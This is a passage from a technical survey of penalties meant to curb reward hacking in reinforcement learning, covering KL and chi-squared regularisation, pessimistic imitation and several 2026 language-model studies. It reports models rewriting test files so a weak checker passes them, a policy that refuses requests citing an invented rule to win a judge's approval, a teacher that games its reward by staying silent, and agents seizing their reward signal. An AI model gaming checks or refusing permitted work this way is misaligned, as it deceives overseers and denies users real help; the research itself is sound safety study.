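2. Train a discriminator on the two sets, so that its raw output d(s,a) estimates ln w.
3. Estimate chi-squared as the learner's average of exp(d) − 1.
4. Subtract (λ/√chi-squared) × (exp(d) − 1) from the proxy reward at each of the learner's steps.
5. Update the policy with PPO on these adjusted rewards.

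The adjustment in step 4 is the derivative of the penalty. Chi-squared is the sum of μ²/ν, minus 1, so its derivative with respect to μ(s,a) is 2w, and the derivative of its square root is w/√chi-squared. Subtracting 1 from w shifts every reward equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. For a KL penalty, step 4 subtracts λd instead.

In the opening example, chi-squared is about 2.0 if the penalty compares only states. The penalty is then 3.2λ for each step in the bad state. Each step outside it receives a bonus of 0.3λ, because the learner spends less time there than the reference policy does.

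Exponentiating a network's output is unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues clip the adjustment and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate chi-squared. Without clipping, numerical errors stopped training. Making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. But clipping also stops the penalty from growing at very high density ratios, where chi-squared is supposed to penalize most heavily.

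### Results in five environments

Besides the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues used four other tasks:

- **Pandemic:** the learner sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** the learner gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a small grid, where standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered.
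- **Language model:** a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The experiments applied KL and chi-squared penalties to actions, to states, and to states and actions together, with several coefficients and five random seeds for each. The language model experiments penalised only actions, since action-level and visitation-level penalties coincide there. The table shows the median true reward at the coefficient selected for each penalty. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

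| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
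| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Visitation-level penalties helped most in glucose control. Under an action-level penalty, the learner gave slightly less insulin at each decision than the reference policy would have, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. None of the 21 combinations of divergence and coefficient tried at the action level beat the reference policy. Penalising states and actions together closed much of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward (81% with KL and 86% with chi-squared). The choice between action-level and visitation-level penalties therefore mattered much more here than the choice of divergence.

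In traffic, action penalties did nearly as well as visitation penalties, probably because a car blocking the ramp has to keep choosing an unusual action and is penalized at every step. In the opening example, a single unusual action is enough to reach the bad state.

Comparing states alone gave the best results in the pandemic task but recovered only about a fifth of the gap. In the traffic task, the KL version had a good median, but its standard deviation across seeds was 22.6, so at least one run still went badly wrong. The theoretical guarantee for a states-only penalty holds only if the reward doesn't depend on the action.

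In the language-model task, Laidlaw and colleagues compared only the two divergences, chi-squared and KL. They also had GPT-4o mini compare responses from the trained and reference policies. With chi-squared, the trained policy won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every run. With KL, its win rate ranged from 12% to 54%, because the policy exploited the proxy in one run.

### Choosing the strength without the true reward

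Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the coefficients in the table. Liu and colleagues object that this is infeasible in practice, because the true reward is unknown during training. The choice can matter a great deal, as the glucose results for KL penalties show:

| Coefficient | Actions | States and actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | −459.9 | −181.6 |
| 0.006 | −154.5 | −61.9 |
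| 0.015 | −84.1 | −48.9 |
| 0.03 | −98.3 | −49.6 |
| 0.06 | −88.6 | −78.3 |
| 0.3 | −73.4 | −127.3 |

In theory, a very strong penalty should return the learner to the reference policy's score of −72.6. With the visitation penalty, the learner instead scored much worse. Discriminator errors are a plausible cause, since a large coefficient magnifies them until they outweigh the proxy reward. An action penalty avoids this problem because it uses exact probabilities.

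Liu and colleagues can set the strength of their max-min method without the true reward, because they choose the assumed correlation r by comparing worst-case returns. They tested the method on the same five tasks and compared it with their own runs of ORPO. Worst-case returns are given in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy, which scores 0 by definition.

| Task | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
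|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min had the better worst case on every task, as expected, since that is what it optimises. ORPO earned more true reward on three tasks, but fell below the reference policy on the pandemic task.

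All the worst-case returns are negative, so the correlation alone does not guarantee that either method's policy improves on the reference policy. Copying the reference policy would have scored 0, so max-min training did not find the best policy for its own objective. These figures exclude situations that the reference policy never visits, where the worst-case return has no lower bound.

The version of max-min that assumes the reward is built from known features did better in this respect. Its worst-case return was 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task when the true reward could use only the proxy's features. When it could use the features of the actual true reward, some of which were missing from training, the returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

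Liu and colleagues also ran ORPO with as much discriminator training as max-min, to separate the effect of the objective from that of the discriminator. With the extra training, ORPO's traffic policy spent 0.018% of its time in situations the reference policy never visits, down from 0.038%, while the max-min policy spent none there. The extra training improved ORPO's worst case on all four tasks where they tried it. It raised the true reward in the pandemic and glucose tasks but lowered it in traffic and the tomato grid, so a more accurate penalty does not always give a better policy.

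Max-min is also sensitive to r. In the traffic task, only two of the nine values tested, 0.3 and 0.4, beat the reference policy. But the worst-case criterion selected 0.3, and in the pandemic task it selected the value with the highest true reward.

In their tomato grid experiments, ORPO's true reward stayed below 1 with coefficients between 0.021 and 0.05, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 8.6 at 0.025 and 8.0 at 0.05. The coefficient alone cannot explain this disagreement, which suggests that the method depends heavily on implementation details.

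### When no penalty weight works

Even a perfectly measured visitation penalty can fail if the desired behaviour is also far from the data. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this problem with three policies in each of four gridworlds. The safe policy had trained in a version of the environment without the exploit, the exploiting policy on the proxy, and the desired policy on the true reward. They then asked whether any λ above zero would rank the desired policy first under

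proxy return − λ × divergence from the safe policy's visits.

Let G be a policy's gain in proxy return over the safe policy, and D its divergence from it. The desired policy beats the safe one if λ < G(desired)/D(desired). It must also beat the exploit, which normally has the larger proxy return. A little algebra shows that some λ satisfies both requirements only if

G(desired)/D(desired) > G(exploit)/D(exploit).

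The desired policy must therefore gain more proxy return per unit of divergence than the exploit does.

Suppose the desired policy gains 4 at a divergence of 2, and the exploit gains 20 at a divergence of 4. The desired policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2, and beats the exploit only if λ is above 16/2 = 8, so no λ lets it beat both. If the exploit's divergence were 20, any λ between 0.89 and 2 would work.

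Opryshko and colleagues ran the test with ten random seeds, for KL and for the square root of chi-squared. They used two kinds of stochastic policy. The softmax policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, and the other takes the best action except for a 5% chance of a random one. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which some λ worked.

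| Policy | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Root chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random | Root chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% random | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the learner earns 1 point per step for each diamond it has delivered and loses 1 for each rock, but a switch changes the proxy so that each rock earns 10. If an exploit gains ten times as much as the desired policy, the penalty rules it out only if its divergence is more than ten times the desired policy's. This is especially difficult with KL, because a policy that spends nearly all its time in situations with density ratio w has a KL of about ln w, so ten times the KL requires a ratio of w¹⁰.

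Absent Supervisor is easier because the safe policy's behaviour is close to the desired behaviour. The shortest route crosses a cell that the learner should avoid, but the proxy punishes crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The safe policy was trained with the supervisor always present, so it learned to go round that cell.

The test ranks three fixed policies and does not train any policy with the penalty. Training might find a fourth policy that scores higher than all three and is still acceptable. The results also depend on how the policies are made random, as the two sets of figures for Box Moving show. Each divergence comes from 1,000 runs, which give little information about situations that the safe policy rarely reaches. Even a positive result is limited, because the λ that works may differ from one seed to the next.

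The difference in reference policies probably explains much of the contrast with Laidlaw and colleagues' success in their own tomato grid. They trained their reference policy on the true reward, then gave it a 10% chance of acting at random. Removing the random actions was enough for a large improvement and required little departure from the reference policy's visits. A safe policy that has learned only part of the task must depart much further from its own visits to perform well.

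The same condition helps explain the glucose results. Giving a little less insulin each time produces a large proxy gain with only a small divergence in actions. The resulting glucose levels produce a large divergence in visits, so there may be a λ that blocks them but allows useful changes. Penalising visits helps when it increases the exploit's divergence more than the desired policy's.

Opryshko and colleagues' own method, modification-considering value learning, uses trusted data to evaluate new experience instead of keeping the policy close to that data. When a new step's reward differs from a learned reward model's prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the learner, one with the new step and one without. It scores both copies using the current reward model and value estimates, and discards the step if including it lowers the score. In the four gridworlds and three simulated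 control tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward.

The method needs initial data without exploits, and it made training on the control tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. In Tomato Watering, it worked only when its model of the environment was unaffected by the false appearance of watered plants. Freezing the reward model after the initial training matched the results of training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the clean data provided much of the protection. The method also does not help if the reward model already gives the exploit a high reward. In a boat race, for example, the designers' reward for collecting boosts leads the learner to circle for them and never finish the course.

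## When the reference policy is itself a learned imitation

The KL penalty in language-model training keeps the learner near an imitator, a model trained to copy the demonstrators, rather than near the demonstrators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail because of this difference.

Learning from data makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty limits KL(learner ‖ imitator). Even together, these don't limit KL(learner ‖ demonstrator), because KL has no triangle inequality. If A and C are both close to B, A can still be infinitely far from C. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose the demonstrator's coin never lands heads, but the imitator, which has seen only finitely many flips, gives heads a probability of 0.1%. KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) is only 0.001 nats. A learner that copies the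 imitator exactly has a KL of zero from it, but an infinite KL from the demonstrator, because it sometimes does something the demonstrator never does.

If the proxy rewards heads, the learner will also raise that 0.1%. A budget of 1 nat lets it choose heads about 22% of the time, and 6.9 nats let it choose heads every time. In general,

KL(learner ‖ demonstrator) = KL(learner ‖ imitator) + the learner's average of ln(imitator/demonstrator).

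The last term is large when the learner favours behaviour whose probability the imitator overestimates. Training the imitator barely corrects these overestimates because it tests the imitator only on what the demonstrator did.

Training the imitator to minimise KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator) would penalise overestimates directly, but it needs information that recordings of people lack. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) analyses this objective for a student model that copies a teacher model. In every version, the student is given at least the teacher's probability for the action taken, whereas recordings show only the action. The paper's guarantees also require the teacher to give nonzero probability to everything a candidate student might do, and the demonstrator with the coin does not meet that condition.

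### Why a careful imitator leaves an opening

A better imitator might seem to solve the problem, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal one. It uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has five steps:

1. Give each program that might describe the demonstrator a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
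2. For each program, write a twin that behaves identically until some chosen event happens, and from then on searches for actions with a near-maximal proxy score. If the twin needs Δ extra bits, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Train on recordings in which the event never happens. Each program and its twin predict these recordings equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
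4. When the event first happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and all of them now follow the same proxy-maximising policy. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it.
5. A learner that switches to the policy has a density ratio of at most 2^Δ, so its KL from the imitator is at most Δ ln 2 nats over the whole rest of its life.

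The extra bits describe the event, the proxy and a target for the search, plus a constant for the search procedure. If Δ were 500 bits, the switch would add at most 347 nats of KL divergence. With the coefficient of 0.001 used for the helpful and harmless assistant, the penalty would be at most about 0.35, which a modest rise in reward would offset.

KL divergence accumulates over time, and the learner adds none while it copies the imitator. So even if it starts in a familiar situation, it can copy the imitator until something unprecedented happens, then use its whole KL budget.

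More training data barely helps. One part of Δ does depend on the history, because the search target includes the imitator's probability for everything that has happened so far. But the number of bits needed to write down that tiny probability to a fixed relative precision grows only with the logarithm of the history's length, and is roughly 50 bits for a trillion tokens.

More data also leaves fewer simple events that have yet to happen. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event of reaching a particular time step, because some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10 billion, have very short descriptions. A learner might have to wait impossibly long for such a step, so the proof shows little about how often simple new events happen in practice. Their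 practical evidence is an analogy with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### What the theorem assumes

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues defend it as an idealisation of careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that a failure in the ideal case is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful. A real imitator might be less open-minded and give strange behaviour almost no probability, or its errors might leave the learner even more room to exploit the proxy.

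The theorem proves that a policy with a near-maximal proxy score exists within the KL limit, but not that training would find it. The result matters for safety only if policies with such scores do badly on the true reward. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could earn the most reward by taking control of the reward signal. The theorem does not depend on heavy-tailed errors, because its proxy is bounded.

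The earlier bounds on the shift in error still hold when the imitator is the reference policy. At a KL divergence of 347 nats, however, they allow any error a bounded proxy can have. A tight enough KL limit keeps that shift small even with an imperfect imitator, but it leaves the learner little room to improve on the imitator.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real imitator leaves a similar loophole by training a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's reference policy. After each reply, a separate sentiment model scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

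The usual fixed penalty per token did not work at any strength tried. Once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the teacher from learning. A network with a hard KL budget for each episode replaced the penalty. For every token, the network determined how much of the remaining budget to use, then mixed its own output with Mixtral's predictions to match. The final budget was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

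With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more rewards in the same transcript. Most of the KL divergence came from the teacher's first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added very little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which added divergence only once and fitted in still more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing or for guaranteed silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

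GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the policy named first, with 95% margins of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues did three runs with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its teacher learned to earn much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore describe what happens when optimisation succeeds but don't measure how often it succeeds.

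A policy that always does something its reference does once in 22,000 conversations has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from that reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the learned policies were further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is a plausible guess, but nobody measured how far the policies were from real teachers.

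They also say that the experiment did not verify one step of their argument, that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. Silence was simple and probably optimal, but it was not simple because it was optimal. They consider both Mixtral and the training too weak to test the theorem directly. The learner can exploit the probability Mixtral gave silence whatever its source, but the experiment doesn't show whether that probability came from something like Bayesian caution or from poor prediction of conversations.

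### Total KL and the per-token average

A budget of 20 nats over a 256-token transcript averages only 0.08 nats per token. Most of the KL divergence comes from the teacher starting the silence, so the average falls as the conversation gets longer, even though the behaviour stays just as strange.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by continuing the training with 512-token episodes and the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. Empty turns remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. The 20-nat teacher in long episodes had the same average KL as the 10-nat teacher in short ones, 0.04 nats per token, but its total budget was large enough for it to switch fully to silence.

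A limit on average KL per token is therefore a poor safeguard for long tasks. At 0.04 nats per token, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens is allowed 400 nats in total, enough for the hypothetical 500-bit switch (about 347 nats). A fixed limit on the total would prevent this, but a longer task may also require a greater number of useful departures from the reference policy, each of which adds to the KL.

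### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed earlier in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its candidate models, so an action gets some probability if any plausible model gives it some. The pessimistic imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator queries the demonstrator for an action.

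Suppose two equally plausible models give three actions these probabilities:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Bayesian imitator | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

A learner that always takes action C has a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats, from the Bayesian imitator, which gives C a probability of 1/20. The pessimistic imitator gives C zero probability, so any finite limit on KL divergence from it rules out C entirely.

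To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true demonstrator is among the candidates and α is less than δ times its starting weight, the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The imitator's probability is in the denominator of the KL, so

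KL(learner ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(learner ‖ demonstrator).

Any limit on the left side therefore also limits the right side, as the designer wanted. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

This guarantee needs a divergence that becomes infinite if the learner gives any probability to something the demonstrator would never do. Total variation, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, stays finite. A limit of 1% lets the learner move 1% of its probability to whatever scores highest on the proxy, even if the demonstrator is perfectly known and would never do it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely. The limit does bound the average harm if the proxy's error is bounded, but it can still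 allow a 1% chance of catastrophe, which may be far too high.

The drawback of the pessimistic guarantee is that the learner may often be unable to act. In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's toy example, an imitator with about half a million candidate models recommended restaurants to a travel agency's clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and the agency lost no clients in 20 runs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that if the probability of asking is cubed at each step and summed over all time, the expected total is finite. This allows the probability of asking at step t to fall as slowly as 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

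Real demonstrators are much harder to describe than that. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour is a billion bits long, its starting weight is 2 to the power of minus a billion, and α has to be smaller still. The imitator would then consider an enormous number of models and ask for help constantly until it had enough data to rule most of them out.

When Cohen and colleagues proposed the method, nobody knew how to approximate it for large models. They suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes are possible unless there is strong reason to think it covers all the plausible explanations. Taking the minimum across the ensemble doesn't remove a mistake that every model makes.

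### Replies and later work

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge outcomes they couldn't achieve. For example, curing malaria deserves a high reward even if nobody would have taken some of the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They aim for agents that are somewhat better than people and not catastrophic, and they expect any penalty of this kind to limit what a superhuman system can achieve.

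Another suggestion from the discussion was to penalise KL at several scales, for example by also comparing summaries of the text. If the reference policy is the same, a limit on total KL already limits the KL between summaries, because summarising can't increase KL. A separate model trained on summaries of human conversations could help if it gave silent teachers a lower probability than Mixtral does.

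The closest practical relative of pessimistic imitation is probably consensus sampling, from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It combines k models, of which at least s should be safe, without knowing which. Each round draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of its s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

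After R rejections, the method gives no output. Its chance of producing something unsafe is at most R times the average for the s safest models. In a test with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images, it returned no doctored images in 30 trials. It gave no output in 37% of trials at R = 1 and in none at R = 4. The hidden messages were easy to expose in this test because the doctored source gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to the others.

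Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree too little for the method to work on long texts. Pessimistic imitation has the same problem. If plausible models disagree on 5% of the probability at each token, the imitator has only a 0.6% chance of writing 100 tokens without asking for help.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), which shares an author with the KL paper, describes a design without a KL penalty. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is large. Once it is used to high rewards, it expects to have little to gain and much to lose from a new scheme. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. The design uses the same open-mindedness that weakens the KL penalty. In an unprecedented situation, an ideal Bayesian predictor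 can't rule out simple surprises, which for this agent include disastrously low rewards.

They prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, and that its own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The agent also hands control to mentors at random to learn from them, and the share of steps it gives them declines slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in their proof gives mentors about 70% of the steps around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

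This agent is also uncomputable, and Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines what happens when a trained model replaces the ideal predictor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's predicted value is at most

p + √(0.35 cη),

where η is the model's excess training loss in bits, and p is the probability that the policy reaches a situation it visits more than c times as often as the training behaviour did. With η = 0.001 and c = 10, the square root is only 0.06. But a planner that seeks out situations missing from the training data can push p to 1, and then the bound guarantees nothing. Suwandi also shows that an approximate agent can hand over control at exactly the same moments as the ideal one and still lose its safety guarantee.

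## Language models that exploit the reward despite a KL penalty

The silent teacher exploited its reward within a fixed KL budget. Most training recipes use a fixed penalty coefficient instead, and in 2026 several groups varied that coefficient to see how it affected exploitation.

### Three sweeps of the coefficient

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task with a deliberately weak checker, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model receives a blank solution file and a test file, and must return the completed solution with the test file unchanged. The checker computes the proxy reward by running the returned solution against the returned test, so a model can pass by rewriting the test. The true reward comes from running the solution against the original test. The exploitation rate is the average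 proxy reward minus the average true reward.

A 3-billion-parameter model first learned from demonstrations written by o4-mini, 10% of which rewrote the test. It then trained on the checker's reward with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The final exploitation rate was above 96% in all three cases. These coefficients are typical of current recipes, but they are small, and the experiment did not include larger ones. If the reference policy exploits the test 10% of the time, a policy that always does so incurs a penalty of only 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, even at the largest coefficient, against a reward of 1.

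Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested larger KL coefficients with a language model as the judge. Their design follows Gao and colleagues', with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They used it to score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller models to predict its scores. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Exploitation was similar at every coefficient. These coefficients are not directly comparable with those in other experiments, because this training method divides score differences by their spread within each group of responses.

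The 14-billion-parameter judge had agreed with the gold judge on ordinary responses at 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before scoring agreed slightly less, at 0.86, yet policies trained against it earned high gold scores by tricking the gold judge. The Llama policy refused the request, cited an invented rule forbidding it, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave such responses high marks even after the experimenters rewrote its instructions to warn against them. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. A high score from a strong language model is therefore weak evidence that a policy is not exploiting its reward, and several results later in this section depend on such scores.

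In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) report a case where the penalty did harm. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, so they could compute the exact probability of each of the 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy was 0.44, and about 13% of its accepted answers were exploits.

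When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty raised accuracy to 0.978 and reduced the share of exploits by about 10 percentage points. With a penalty coefficient of 0.3, accuracy reached only 0.821 and the share of exploits stayed at its starting level. A wrong answer accepted on one problem is rejected on the other 63, so training a single network on all the problems makes it less likely to give that answer anywhere. The penalty removed this benefit, which separate copies of the network, one per problem, cannot have.

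The effect reverses when every problem accepts the same wrong answer, because training on each problem then encourages that answer on all the others. At the learning rate Li and colleagues selected, the average share of exploits rose by only 3 points, with large differences between runs. At three times that rate, the share rose by 60 points. A penalty that preserved the original share would help in this case. The model is tiny and the experimenters planted the exploits, so the exact numbers may not hold for large models.

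### Distance without direction

The best policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference policy by exp(reward/λ), so it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses with the same reward. Li and colleagues use this known result as their baseline. If a checker accepts both a correct answer and an exploit, the penalty limits how far the policy moves towards accepted responses, but does not make the correct answer more likely relative to the exploit.

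Suppose the reference policy answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, exploits the checker 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. The table shows the best policy at several KL penalty coefficients.

| Coefficient λ | Correct | Exploit | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 3 | 25% | 12% | 63% |
| 1 | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

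Correct answers stay twice as common as exploits throughout. A coefficient large enough to hold exploits near their original level also prevents most of the learning. This partly explains the result at a coefficient of 0.3 in the multiplication task, where the formula multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by only exp(1/0.3), or 28. If the original model gives an accepted answer to a problem 3% of the time, the best penalised policy does so only 46% of the time.

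The formula does not explain why exploitation in Countdown-Code went above 96%. On problems that the reference policy never solves, the exploit is the only accepted response, so the best policy always exploits. On the other problems, training must have moved far from the formula's optimum. With a weak penalty, the outcome depends heavily on which accepted behaviour training reinforces fastest. Li and colleagues suggest that rewriting the test file is like their shared wrong answer, because the same trick works on every problem, but they have not tested this on a large model.

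Another explanation, from Damani and colleagues, is that KL compares individual tokens, whereas exploitation is a property of the whole response, and that an exploit can reuse many of the reference policy's tokens. The second point is right, but the first needs qualifying, because the token-level terms add up to the KL between whole responses. The exploit does raise the penalty, but only slightly, because changing a test may take only a few improbable tokens.

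The KL penalty is larger for exploits that the reference policy would almost never produce, and it can help a good deal against them. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with another small language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after it. With a KL penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. The exploits included excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which were probably rare in the original model's answers.

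A checker's verdicts do not show whether a given exploit is rare under the reference policy, because that depends on the policy itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general limit on what such verdicts can show. Suppose a checker accepts two kinds of answer, A and B. In one world A is correct and B is an exploit, and in the other it is the reverse. The prompts, responses and verdicts are the same in both worlds, so any training rule that uses only these behaves identically in both. If it makes exploits rarer in one world, it makes correct answers rarer in the other.

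The only information a KL penalty adds is the reference policy, which is also the same in both worlds, so the penalty can't guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. The proof covers the worst case, and a penalty can still work well when the reference policy happens to favour correct answers. A guarantee needs information about correctness from a source other than the checker, and demonstrations could provide it.

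### Correctness multiplied by resemblance

Damani and colleagues' method, verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), trains a discriminator alongside the policy, as GAIL does. The reward is

(1 if the checker accepts the response, otherwise 0) × D,

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. In two of their three tasks the demonstrators were people. A rejected response earns nothing however natural it looks, so the discriminator trains only on accepted responses.

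The average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average D over accepted responses. With μ for the distribution of the learner's accepted responses and ν for the demonstrations, the best discriminator is D = ν/(ν + μ), as in GAIL, and its average over μ is

the sum of μν/(μ + ν) = 1/2 − 1/4 × the sum of (μ − ν)²/(μ + ν).

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, an f-divergence that is zero when the distributions match, so at a given pass rate the policy gets the most reward by matching the demonstrations. Because of the multiplication, a wrong response gets 0. AIRL's reward, −ln w, would give −2.3 to a correct response that was ten times too common, so the policy could get more reward by failing. D avoids this because it is always between 0 and 1.

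On Countdown-Code, VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, almost as high as training on the true reward did, with an exploitation rate of 1%. Exploitation rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once exploits became common, the discriminator learned to identify them as model outputs.

The discriminator's arithmetic supports this. Suppose it can detect only whether a response exploits the test, as 10% of the demonstrations do. If 90% of the policy's accepted responses are exploits, an exploit gets D = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and an honest solution gets 0.9. But if only 1% are exploits, an exploit gets 0.91 and an honest solution 0.48. A perfect discriminator would then push exploitation back up, towards 10% or beyond, since honest attempts can also be wrong. The measured 1% is better than exact matching would give. One possible reason is that exploits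 this rare seldom appear in the sampled responses, so training rarely reinforces them. Another set of demonstrations might not give such a good result.

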